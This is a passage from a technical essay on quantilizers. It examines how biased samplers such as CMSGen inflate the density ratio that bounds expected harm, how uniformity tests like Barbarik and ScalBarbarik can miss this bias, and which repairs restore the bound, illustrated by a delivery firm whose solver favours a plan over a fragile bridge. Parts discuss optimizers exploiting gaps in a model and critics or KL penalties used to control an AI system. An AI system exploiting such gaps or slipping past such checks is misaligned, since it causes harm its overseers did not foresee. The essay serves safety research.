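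The first experiments used ε = 0.6 and η = 0.9, which set the rejection limit at a total variation distance of 0.45. Later experiments mostly used ε = 0.3 and η = 1.8, which reduced the number of draws from 1.73 million to 1,836 but raised the limit to 0.9. A sampler that ignored 89% of the solutions and drew uniformly from the rest would be within this limit. A sampler that returned the same harmful plan 89% of the time and otherwise drew uniformly would also be within it, at an expected cost of about £89,000 a day.

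In practice Barbarik would almost certainly catch the second sampler, because the harmful plan would appear in the first few pairs. Its chance of catching a sampler depends on how many pairs it examines. With the later settings, the published formulas give 36 pairs and 51 draws for each. The sampler that returns a harmful plan 1% of the time would pass about 70% of the time, because the plan would probably not appear in any of the 36 pairs. A sampler that returned the plan 8% of the time would still pass 5% of the time. A single pass therefore gives the firm 95% confidence only that no harmful plan has a probability above 8%, and a plan with that probability would cost about £8,100 a day.

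Like a total variation guarantee, this limit would not shrink if the firm found a safer base distribution.

Pairing is more powerful if the firm already suspects a particular plan. The firm can then skip the first step, put the suspect plan in a formula with an ordinary one, and compare them directly, however rare both are. This could help with a known worry, such as the old bridge, but not with a gap in the model that nobody has thought of.

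### A sampler tuned to pass

Developers can also use a fast test to adjust a program until it passes. Golia, Soos and colleagues (2021) did this in *Designing Samplers is Easy*, turning the SAT solver CryptoMiniSat into a sampler called CMSGen. CMSGen searches much as other SAT solvers do, but it picks each variable at random, sets it to true or false with equal probability, and restarts after 100 contradictions. The researchers ran Barbarik on each version, counted the formulas that led to a rejection, and changed settings such as the restart interval.

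The final version passed on all 50 formulas, as did UniGen3. STS passed on 14 and QuickSampler on none. On a separate set of formulas, CMSGen was on average more than 420 times as fast as UniGen3. In tests of configurable software, 1,000 samples from CMSGen covered nearly all the valid pairs of features in almost every system, compared with averages of 80% for STS and 52% for QuickSampler.

Golia and colleagues do not claim that CMSGen is uniform on every formula, and they expect that someone could construct formulas on which it does badly. Test results are also weaker evidence of uniformity if they were used to choose the sampler's settings, much as a high proxy utility is weaker evidence of a good plan once a search has selected for it.

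CMSGen's basic procedure produced a ratio of 1.125 on the clause "x₁ or x₂" and a largest ratio of about 130,000 on 100 separate clauses of this kind. On the 100 clauses, its total variation distance from uniform is only about 0.64, so Barbarik with η = 1.8 is not required to reject it. The solutions with the largest ratio have exactly one true variable in each clause. Together they have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³, so seeing one would take about three trillion draws.

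The same example shows how subquery consistency can fail. In one solution, both variables are true in 25 of the clauses, and in another, both are true in 33. On the original formula, the procedure returns the first solution about 26 times as often as the second. On a formula that allows only these two solutions, it returns them about equally often, because the first coin toss for a variable on which they differ decides between them. Barbarik's extra variables may disturb this slightly. Restricting the formula to two solutions therefore removes the bias that the comparison is meant to detect, which may partly explain why Barbarik accepted CMSGen so consistently.

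### A harder version of the test

CMSGen's success led several of the same researchers to design a stricter test, ScalBarbarik, described in *On Quantitative Testing of Samplers* (Soos, Golia and colleagues, 2022). They suspected that frequent restarts push CMSGen towards solutions that are easy to find. Like the earlier test, ScalBarbarik builds a formula around two solutions, but it attaches a hard puzzle to one and an easy puzzle to the other.

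The difficult puzzle is to find an input for which SHA-1, a function that scrambles data, gives a required output. More rounds of scrambling make the puzzle harder. Both puzzles have the same number of answers, so a uniform sampler would still return each of the two solutions half the time.

The number of rounds made a large difference to CMSGen's results on the 50 formulas:

| Rounds of scrambling | CMSGen accepted | UniGen3 accepted |
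|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 11 | 41 | 50 |
| 12 | 19 | 50 |
| 13 | 0 | 50 |

ScalBarbarik rejected STS and QuickSampler every time. Making CMSGen restart less often improved its results but slowed it down. ScalBarbarik needed 18 rounds to reject CMSGen on all 50 formulas when CMSGen restarted after every 300 contradictions, and 22 rounds when it restarted after every 500.

These rejections show that CMSGen is not uniform on formulas that contain a hard puzzle. They are weaker evidence about the 50 original formulas, because the test added the puzzle. But a delivery problem can contain a similar difficulty. Plans that fit a tight schedule may be hard to find, while those that use the old bridge may be easy to find because the bridge saves time and leaves slack elsewhere. If only 1% of near-optimal plans were easy to find and a sampler returned nothing else, each of those plans would be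 100 times as likely as under uniform sampling.

Barbarik's original verdict has persisted despite this correction. *SAT-sampling for statistical significance testing in sparse contingency tables* (2025) found CMSGen faster than UniGen3 and describes it as controlling the total distance from uniform, which Golia and colleagues did not claim. *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* (October 2026) presented GPAP-S, a sampler that runs on graphics processors and has no formal guarantee of uniformity. The paper evaluates GPAP-S with Barbarik at the 2021 settings, η = 1.8 and 1,836 draws. Barbarik accepted both GPAP-S and CMSGen on all 65 formulas.

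### What repeated solutions reveal

In a March 2025 study, Zeyen and colleagues applied five statistical tests to seven samplers, using 195 formulas. Only UniGen3 passed all five tests. SPUR, which in theory samples exactly uniformly, failed several.

SPUR's failure is awkward because the Barbarik experiments of 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2026 used it as the trusted sampler. SPUR's theorem applies to its algorithm, and a program can depart from its algorithm because of a bug or a poor source of random numbers. A small bias in SPUR would probably not change Barbarik's results much, since Barbarik uses SPUR only to supply solutions that the sampler under test neglects. But if a firm relied on SPUR's theorem when choosing its plans, the guarantee might not hold for the program it runs.

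One kind of evidence in the study bears directly on the density ratio. It is the number of repeated pairs, meaning pairs of draws that return the same solution. Suppose the target is uniform over N solutions and the sampler makes n independent draws, which form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A given pair matches with probability Σ P(a)² under the sampler and 1/N under uniform sampling. The ratio of observed to expected repeats therefore estimates

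N·Σ P(a)² = Σ P(a)·[P(a)/(1/N)]

The right-hand side is the average, over the sampler's own draws, of each solution's probability under the sampler divided by its probability under the uniform distribution. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so this is a lower bound on the largest such ratio. For a q-quantilizer, dividing the average by q gives a lower bound on R.

The formula gives 250 for the solver that returns one of ten harmful plans half the time. The true largest ratio relative to the near-optimal set is 500, so counting repeats would give an estimate half the true value.

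Zeyen and colleagues expected about ten repeated pairs. The table shows their averages alongside the results of the two other tests. The factors in the last column are inferred from the repeat counts; Zeyen and colleagues did not publish them.

| Sampler | Barbarik: formulas accepted, of 50 | ScalBarbarik, 13 rounds: formulas accepted, of 50 | Average repeated pairs | Implied lower limit on the largest ratio |
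|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniGen3 | 50 | 50 | 10.23 | about 1 |
| STS | 14 | 0 | 16.09 | 1.6 |
| QuickSampler | 0 | 0 | 487.99 | 49 |
| CMSGen | 50 | 0 | 77,232 | 7,700 |

If these factors held for the firm's plans and q were 0.01, R would be at least 160 for STS, 4,900 for QuickSampler and 770,000 for CMSGen, compared with 100 for an exact quantilizer. But the factors are averages over formulas, and a few formulas with extreme counts could account for most of the total. CMSGen's factor of 7,700 means that at least one formula had a ratio that large, though the ratio for a typical formula could be much smaller.

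The CMSGen figure also needs checking because the calculation assumes independent draws. If a test program collects its draws in batches and starts each batch with the same default random seed, every batch will be identical. With 16 identical batches of 625 draws, even a uniform sampler would produce 75,000 repeated pairs, which is close to CMSGen's average. Such an error would also help explain why CMSGen did much worse than STS here but much better than STS when tested with Barbarik. Either reused seeds or a biased search could produce these averages, so the figure of 7,700 is provisional until somebody repeats the count with a different seed for each batch.

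The distinction would not help a firm whose software always used the default seed, because a fixed seed gives one plan all the probability.

A low repeat count is useful evidence if costs are bounded, because the same average determines the chi-squared divergence from uniform. If the factor for the firm's 10,000 near-optimal plans were exactly 1.023, as UniGen3's average suggests, bias could add at most about £480 a day to the expected cost of £100. The firm would need far more than ten expected repeats to be sure of this for a single problem, because with ten, the count typically varies by about three in either direction by chance.

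Counting repeated draws does little to detect one rare, heavily favoured plan. If a sampler gives one of N plans probability p and is otherwise uniform, the expected number of repeats is about 1 + Np² times what a uniform sampler would give. With a trillion plans and p at one in ten million, the favoured plan is 100,000 times too likely, but the expected number of repeats rises by only 1%. Even ten expected repeats would take about 4.5 million draws.

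### Tests for other distributions

A base distribution that imitates dispatchers is not uniform, so the firm would need a test that allows for weights. Barbarik2, which Meel and colleagues introduced in 2020, is such a test, but the number of draws it needs grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. If dispatchers use some plans 1,000 times as often as others, the squared ratio is a million.

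*On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (Pote and Meel, 2023) removes this dependence with a test called Barbarik3, which groups solutions of similar target probability and compares pairs within each group. The number of draws it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables. Barbarik3 reached a verdict on all 87 formulas taken from practical problems, while Barbarik2 finished on only 16.

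The two tests disagreed about a weighted version of STS on one small formula. Barbarik2 accepted it after 24 million draws, and Barbarik3 rejected it after 30,000. The results may both be correct, because either test may accept or reject a sampler that is neither close to the target distribution nor far from it. Barbarik3's experiments again used a rejection limit of 0.9 in total variation distance.

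Barbarik3 also needs the exact target probability of each solution it draws. In the experiments, a program called WAPS provided these probabilities by converting each formula into a form that also allows exact sampling. A firm that could convert its own formula this way would not need the fast sampler.

More recent work has mainly made testing faster or extended it to other kinds of sampler. Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning*, present Lachesis, a test up to 1,000 times as fast as earlier ones. It checks programs that draw numbers from standard distributions, such as the Poisson distribution, by restricting them to chosen intervals. Lachesis works even when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, but its guarantee of rejecting bad samplers is also stated only in terms of total variation distance. *Tight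 Bounds for Equivalence Testing with Non-Adaptive Conditional Samples* (2026), whose algorithm and analysis came from a collaboration with an AI model, studies tests that compare two unknown distributions and must choose all their restrictions in advance, whereas Barbarik chooses each pair of outcomes after seeing what the samplers return.

### When a test is worth its cost

A test result also applies only to the formula the firm tested. The delivery firm's formula changes whenever its orders do, and a sampler that is nearly uniform on one formula may be heavily biased on the next.

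A new test each morning would take 36 draws from a trusted uniform sampler. The firm needs only one plan, so it could use one of those draws instead. Testing makes more sense for engineers who want many thousands of samples from a single formula, because they can use a slow, trusted sampler for the few dozen test draws and a fast one for the rest.

Even then, a strong assurance requires many samples. If a plan can do £100,000 of damage, the test must rule out favoured plans with a total probability above one in 100,000 to limit the undetected part of the expected cost to £1 a day. At 95% confidence, this takes about 300,000 pairs and as many draws from the trusted sampler. Those draws would be enough to give the firm a plan a day for 820 years.

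## What can restore a guarantee when the only fast sampler is biased?

A firm with a biased solver can reject plans that the solver returns too often, add its own randomness, guard against fewer kinds of harm, or settle for less optimization.

### Rejecting plans that come up too often

Suppose the firm can calculate P(a), the probability that the solver returns plan a. It chooses a cap M, runs the solver, and accepts the plan with probability

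min(1, M·γ(a)/P(a))

If it rejects the plan, it runs the solver again. This procedure is called thinning. The chance that one run returns plan a and the firm accepts it is P(a) times the acceptance probability, which is min(P(a), Mγ(a)). Let Z be the sum of these chances over all plans, so that Z is the probability that a run ends in acceptance. Retrying until a run succeeds divides each plan's chance by Z:

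P′(a) = min(P(a), Mγ(a))/Z ≤ (M/Z)·γ(a)

The new R is therefore at most M/Z, and the firm needs 1/Z runs on average.

In the million-plan example, the solver returns each of the ten harmful plans with probability 0.05 and each of the other 9,990 near-optimal plans with probability about 0.00005. With M = 100, the cap is 0.0001, so the firm accepts a harmful plan once in every 500 times the solver returns one, and always accepts the others. Z is 0.501, which means about two runs per accepted plan. R falls from 50,000 to about 200, and the expected cost falls from £50,000 to about £200 a day.

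A cap of M = 50 works even better, because it gives all 10,000 plans the same 0.00005 chance of being drawn and accepted in a run. The firm then has an exact 0.01-quantilizer with an expected cost of £100, and it still needs an average of only two runs per accepted plan.

The right cap depends on the solver. If the solver returned the ten harmful plans 99.9% of the time, M = 100 would leave R at 50,000, because half the accepted plans would still be harmful. M = 0.1 would reduce R to 100, but the firm would need 1,000 runs per plan.

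Thinning cannot add plans that the solver never returns. If the plans the solver can return have total probability s under γ, any way of choosing among them has an R of at least 1/s. A solver with a fixed seed is the extreme case, because it returns the same plan after every rejection. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* similarly proves that no number of draws is guaranteed to get arbitrarily close to the target distribution if only its total variation distance from the available distribution is known.

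Z is easy to estimate because it is an average. If the firm accepts about half of 1,000 plans, it can be 95% confident that Z is above 0.47 and therefore that R is below 213 when M = 100. Thinning also covers favoured plans too rare to appear in a test, because it applies the cap whenever a plan comes up.

If dispatchers can supply plans from γ, the firm does not need to know Z at all. It runs the solver once and uses a dispatcher's plan after a rejection. This adds (1 − Z)γ(a) to the probability of each plan, so

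P′(a) ≤ (M + 1 − Z)·γ(a)

R is then at most M + 1 for any solver. With M = 100, the expected cost in the example is £100.50 a day, but the firm uses an ordinary dispatcher's plan on about half the days.

### Thinning as a published method

Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, developed the same rule for generating text and called it quasi-rejection sampling. Their program draws from a convenient distribution, the proposal, and accepts each draw with probability

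min(1, target probability/(β × proposal probability))

Increasing β brings the output closer to the target but lowers the acceptance rate. (If the target is γ, β corresponds to 1/M.)

Their main theorem limits the total variation distance from the target, which would not protect the firm against an unbounded cost. But the formula for the output distribution also limits the density ratio. For each output, it takes the smaller of the target probability and β times the proposal probability, then rescales these values to add up to 1. If they add up to z before rescaling, no output can be more than 1/z times as likely as under the target.

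One example shows how small this factor can be. The target and proposal are Poisson distributions with means 11 and 10, respectively. Ordinary rejection sampling is impossible because the ratio of the target to the proposal grows without limit for large numbers. Quasi-rejection sampling with an acceptance rate of one in four keeps the total variation distance from the target below 0.0001. The formula also implies that the sampler produces no number with more than about 1.0001 times its probability under the target.

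Another experiment by Eikema and colleagues amounts to quantilizing. The target was the language model GPT-2's own distribution, restricted to texts containing the word "Wikileaks", so q was the probability that GPT-2 would use the word. They tried three proposals, which were GPT-2 itself, GPT-2 with prompts about Wikileaks, and a version fine-tuned for the task. A good proposal produces texts containing the word much faster than unaided GPT-2, and thinning corrects its bias.

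### Which samplers reveal their probabilities

Language models are well suited to thinning because they generate text one token at a time, with a known probability for each token. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. Huang and colleagues rely on this in their framework for analysing best-of-N, where each query returns an answer and its probability under the model. A firm could train a similar model to write delivery plans and thin its output.

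When a model reasons before it answers, many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so the answer's probability is a sum over all of them, which nobody can calculate. The firm can instead thin the reasoning and answer together, if γ comes from a model that also assigns a probability to each pair. If no pair is more than M/Z times as likely after thinning as under γ, then no answer is either, because an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the pairs that contain it.

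Most optimization solvers do not output P(a), for much the same reason. In the example "x₁ or x₂", the solution with only x₁ true has probability 3/8, an average over the two orders in which the solver might set the variables. Twenty variables can be set in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and backtracking and restarts add more ways to reach the same solution. Samplers based on Markov chains cannot provide the probabilities of their outputs either, as Eikema and colleagues point out.

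The firm could estimate P(a) by running the solver repeatedly. In 100,000 runs, each of the ten harmful plans would appear about 5,000 times and each of the others about five times, so the firm would know which plans to thin without knowing that they are harmful. But in a problem with 2¹⁰⁰ plans, even a heavily favoured plan could appear too rarely for the firm to estimate its probability this way.

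Errors in the reported probabilities can weaken the guarantee. If the reported P(a) is k times too low for some plan, the bound on R rises to kM/Z. Overestimating P(a) is safer because it only makes the firm reject the plan more often.

Errors in γ matter in the same way. If the firm thins relative to a model of its dispatchers, and the model makes some harmful plan 1,000 times as likely as the dispatchers do, thinning allows that plan 1,000 times the probability it would allow if the model were accurate. Similarly, *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows theoretically that a KL penalty may not reliably control an advanced reinforcement learning agent if the penalty measures distance from a predictive model of a trusted policy, not from the policy itself. A cap on the density ratio is stricter than a KL penalty, but it also depends on an accurate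 model of γ.

### Mixing and noise

If the solver's probabilities are unavailable, the firm can use a plan from γ with probability λ and the solver's plan the rest of the time. Each density ratio becomes (1 − λ) times its old value plus λ, so

R′ = (1 − λ)·R + λ

Using dispatchers' plans half the time only reduces the example's expected cost from £50,000 to about £25,000 a day. To bring R down to 200, the firm could use the solver on only one day in 251. Thinning with dispatchers' plans as a fallback brings R down to about 100 while still using the solver's plans half the time, because it mainly rejects the plans that come up too often. Mixing also requires a known upper limit on the solver's R. Without one, the firm would have to assume the worst case of a million and use the solver about once in 5,000 days.

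Adding noise can help more. Suppose the firm divides N equally likely plans into groups of m and replaces the solver's plan with a random member of its group. Then no plan has a probability above 1/m, so R is at most N/m however biased the solver is. With a million plans and groups of 10,000, R is at most 100.

This is useful only if the plans in each group are about equally good. Departure times may meet this condition. If a van can leave at any time within half an hour, and γ spreads departures evenly over that period, choosing the time at random removes the unbounded ratio caused by always picking one instant. Routes are harder to group because similar routes can differ greatly in harm.

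Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Purifying Approximate Differential Privacy with Randomized Post-processing*, combine mixing with noise. They start with a procedure that satisfies approximate differential privacy and turn it into one that satisfies the pure version, which caps the density ratio. The method has two steps:

1. With a small probability ω, replace the output with a uniformly random point from a bounded convex region.
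2. Add Laplace noise, whose density falls exponentially with distance.

The first step puts some probability near every point in the region, so each output is a short distance from an ideal counterpart. The noise then hides that distance, as in the 2023 method for private learning.

The distance is proportional to (δ/2ω)^(1/d), where δ is the error that approximate privacy allows and d is the number of dimensions. With d = 100, ω = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this factor is 0.91, so the noise would obscure the result. Reducing the factor to 0.01 would require δ = 2 × 10⁻²⁰².

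For finite sets, Lin and colleagues write each item as a string of d bits, treat the string as a corner of a cube, apply the method inside the cube and round to the nearest corner. Their theorem requires

δ < ε^d/(2d)^(3d)

Encoding each of a million plans takes 20 bits, so with ε = 1, δ must be below about 10⁻⁹⁶. But a sampler within a total variation distance of 10⁻⁹⁶ of the exact 0.01-quantilizer hardly needs correcting, since the error could raise R by only 10⁻⁹⁰. The biased solver is at a distance of 0.499, so the theorem does not apply to it.

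Purification is therefore better suited to continuous choices and samplers that are already extremely accurate. Even then, the noise can push a departure time past the latest one permitted. Moving it back to the limit would preserve the privacy guarantee, but that single instant would then have positive probability, and the quantilizer's bound would no longer hold if γ is smooth.

### Guarding against fewer kinds of harm

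Knowing the maximum cost does little to limit the expected cost of a heavily biased solver. In the example, the solver's excess probability above a ratio of 100 is 0.499. With a maximum cost of £100,000, the limit on its expected cost is still £50,000 a day. The firm would have to lower the maximum itself, perhaps by using only vans too light to do more than £500 of damage. The expected cost could then not exceed £500, whichever plan the solver chose.

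A comment on Taylor's September 2015 post about quantilizers suggested guarding only against harms that an efficient program could learn to recognize. In one version of this idea, a critic looks at an action and bets, at fixed odds, that it came from the AI system and not from γ.

Suppose actions come from the two sources equally often, and the critic stakes an amount f(a) between 0 and 1. It wins f(a) if the action came from the system and loses M·f(a) if it came from γ. Its average profit is proportional to

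E_P[f] − M·E_γ[f]

If no critic in a given class can make a profit, then for any measure of harm proportional to one of those critics' stakes, the system's expected harm is at most M times the expected harm under γ.

The critic does not need to know which actions are harmful. In the example, half of the solver's plans use the old bridge, but only one in 100,000 plans from γ does, so a critic that bets whenever a plan uses the bridge makes a large profit at M = 100. Developers could train the system and the critic together until the profit disappears. This requires only draws from P and γ, not their probabilities. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* likewise compares a system's behaviour with a "natural" distribution, because human judgments used as training data may not settle unusual cases.

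Complexity theorists study a formal version of this condition. In Impagliazzo and McGuire (2020), *Comparing computational entropies below majority*, a distribution has pseudodensity if every test f in a chosen class satisfies

E_P[f] ≤ (E_γ[f] + κ)/q

Here γ is uniform and κ is a small allowance for error. If κ were zero and the class contained every possible test, this would be the quantilizer's bound.

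When accidents are rare, the allowance can make up most of the bound. With q = 0.01 and κ = 0.001, the solver could use the bridge about 10.1% of the time, at an expected cost of £10,100 a day, compared with £100 under the exact bound. To keep the extra cost to £100, κ could be at most 0.00001, and the critic would need a very large number of plans to detect such small differences.

The dense model theorem applies to a system that has pseudodensity for a somewhat larger class of tests, which includes majority votes among the original ones. For any such system, there is another distribution that has a true density ratio of at most 1/q and that the original tests can barely distinguish from the system. On those tests, the system therefore behaves almost like one with a real cap. Impagliazzo and McGuire prove that this conclusion can fail for classes too weak to take majority votes, such as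 shallow circuits of limited size. Even then, the limit on each cost in the class holds.

Such a class of tests might also help approximate the missing probabilities. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2023) describes a theorem stating that any function with values between 0 and 1, however complex, has a simpler substitute that the tests cannot distinguish from it to within an error of e. Computing the substitute takes on the order of 1/e² calls to the tests.

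To apply this to the solver, the firm would have to divide its density ratios by 50,000 to bring them between 0 and 1. Getting event probabilities right to within 0.001 would then require an e of 2 × 10⁻⁸, which makes 1/e² equal to 2.5 × 10¹⁵. Finding the substitute may also be computationally hard.

The firm gives up protection against harm that its critics cannot recognize. If the solver favoured plans with a dangerous combination of loads and departure times that no critic could learn to detect, the system would pass. Like the discriminators in the reinforcement learning experiments, critics may also miss harms that are simple but rare.

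### Asking for less optimization

A larger q strengthens the guarantee and makes sampling easier. Raising q from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts both the limit on expected harm and the average number of draws the firm needs from γ by a factor of ten. If plan quality is normally distributed, the average plan in the best 1% is 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and the average plan in the best 10% is 1.75 above it. The larger q therefore gives up about a third of the improvement over the mean.

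The firm has to change its sampler to get this benefit. If it relaxes the cut-off but the solver still ends at the same ten harmful plans half the time, R remains 50,000.

Building a plan in stages saves time but does not strengthen the guarantee. Foster and colleagues show that, under extra assumptions, a language model can learn efficiently step by step if the base model covers good choices at each token, even if it rarely produces a good complete answer. A delivery firm could pick the best of 100 options at each of ten stages, using 1,000 draws in all. But the density ratios from each stage multiply, so R could be as high as 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰.

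A better option is to optimize only a part of the plan that is small enough to list completely. The firm draws a dispatcher's plan from γ, keeps most of it, and reconsiders the order of one van's eight stops. There are 40,320 orders, so a computer can check them all and quantilize exactly. Let s be the part the firm keeps and t the order of the stops. Then

P(s, t) = γ(s)·P(t|s) ≤ γ(s)·γ(t|s)/q = γ(s, t)/q

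R is at most 1/q relative to the full base distribution, even though the computer lists only a tiny share of the possible plans. The firm must choose which van to reconsider without looking at the order it is about to replace. It must also draw s from γ, because if a solver supplied s, the solver's bias would remain. This improves only one van's route, and repeating the process for ten vans with q = 0.1 would raise the limit on R to 10¹⁰.

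If the firm knows about a gap in the model, it can add the missing constraint and have a verifier check it. In the earlier two-van schedule, adding the 23-tonne limit reduces maximum earnings from £400 to £380 a week and prevents the damage.

But the best schedule now puts exactly 23 tonnes on the bridge. If the true limit were 22 tonnes, a solver that always returned the best schedule would crack the bridge every week. A uniform draw from the 19 remaining near-optimal schedules would crack it 16% of the time, because three of them put 23 tonnes on it. An added constraint protects against one known gap, but the solver can still favour plans that exploit an error in the constraint or a gap nobody has noticed.

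### Comparing the repairs

The table compares the requirements, running time and guarantee of each repair.

| Repair | What the firm needs | Running time | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinning with retries | P(a) and γ(a) for each plan returned | 1/Z solver runs on average | R ≤ M/Z |
| Thinning with a dispatcher's plan after a rejection | The same, plus draws from γ | One solver run | R ≤ M + 1 |
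| Mixing | Draws from γ and a limit on the solver's R | At most one solver run | R falls to (1 − λ)R + λ |
| Purification | A bounded convex region and an extremely small initial error | One sampler run plus a quick noise step | Density ratio within a chosen factor |
| Recognizable costs only | A class of critics and many draws from P and γ | Training the critics and the system | About 1/q times γ's cost, plus an allowance, for costs in the class |
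| Larger q | Draws from γ and the cut-off | 1/q draws on average | R ≤ 1/q |
| Listing part of the plan | One draw from γ and the weights of the alternatives | Time to list every alternative | R ≤ 1/q |
| Added constraint | Knowledge of the gap | One solver run, possibly slower | No harm from that gap if the constraint is correct |

For a firm with competent dispatchers, a larger q or a partial listing is probably the best place to start, since neither requires knowing the solver's bias. Thinning is more attractive if the firm needs more optimization and can train a plan generator that reports its probabilities.

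Adding constraints works well alongside any repair that caps R, because it lowers the expected cost that the cap multiplies. If new constraints removed nine of the ten harmful plans from γ, its expected cost would fall from £1 to 10p a day. Thinning with M = 100 and using a dispatcher's plan after each rejection would then limit the expected cost to £10.10 a day, including the harm from the remaining plan, which nobody had identified.
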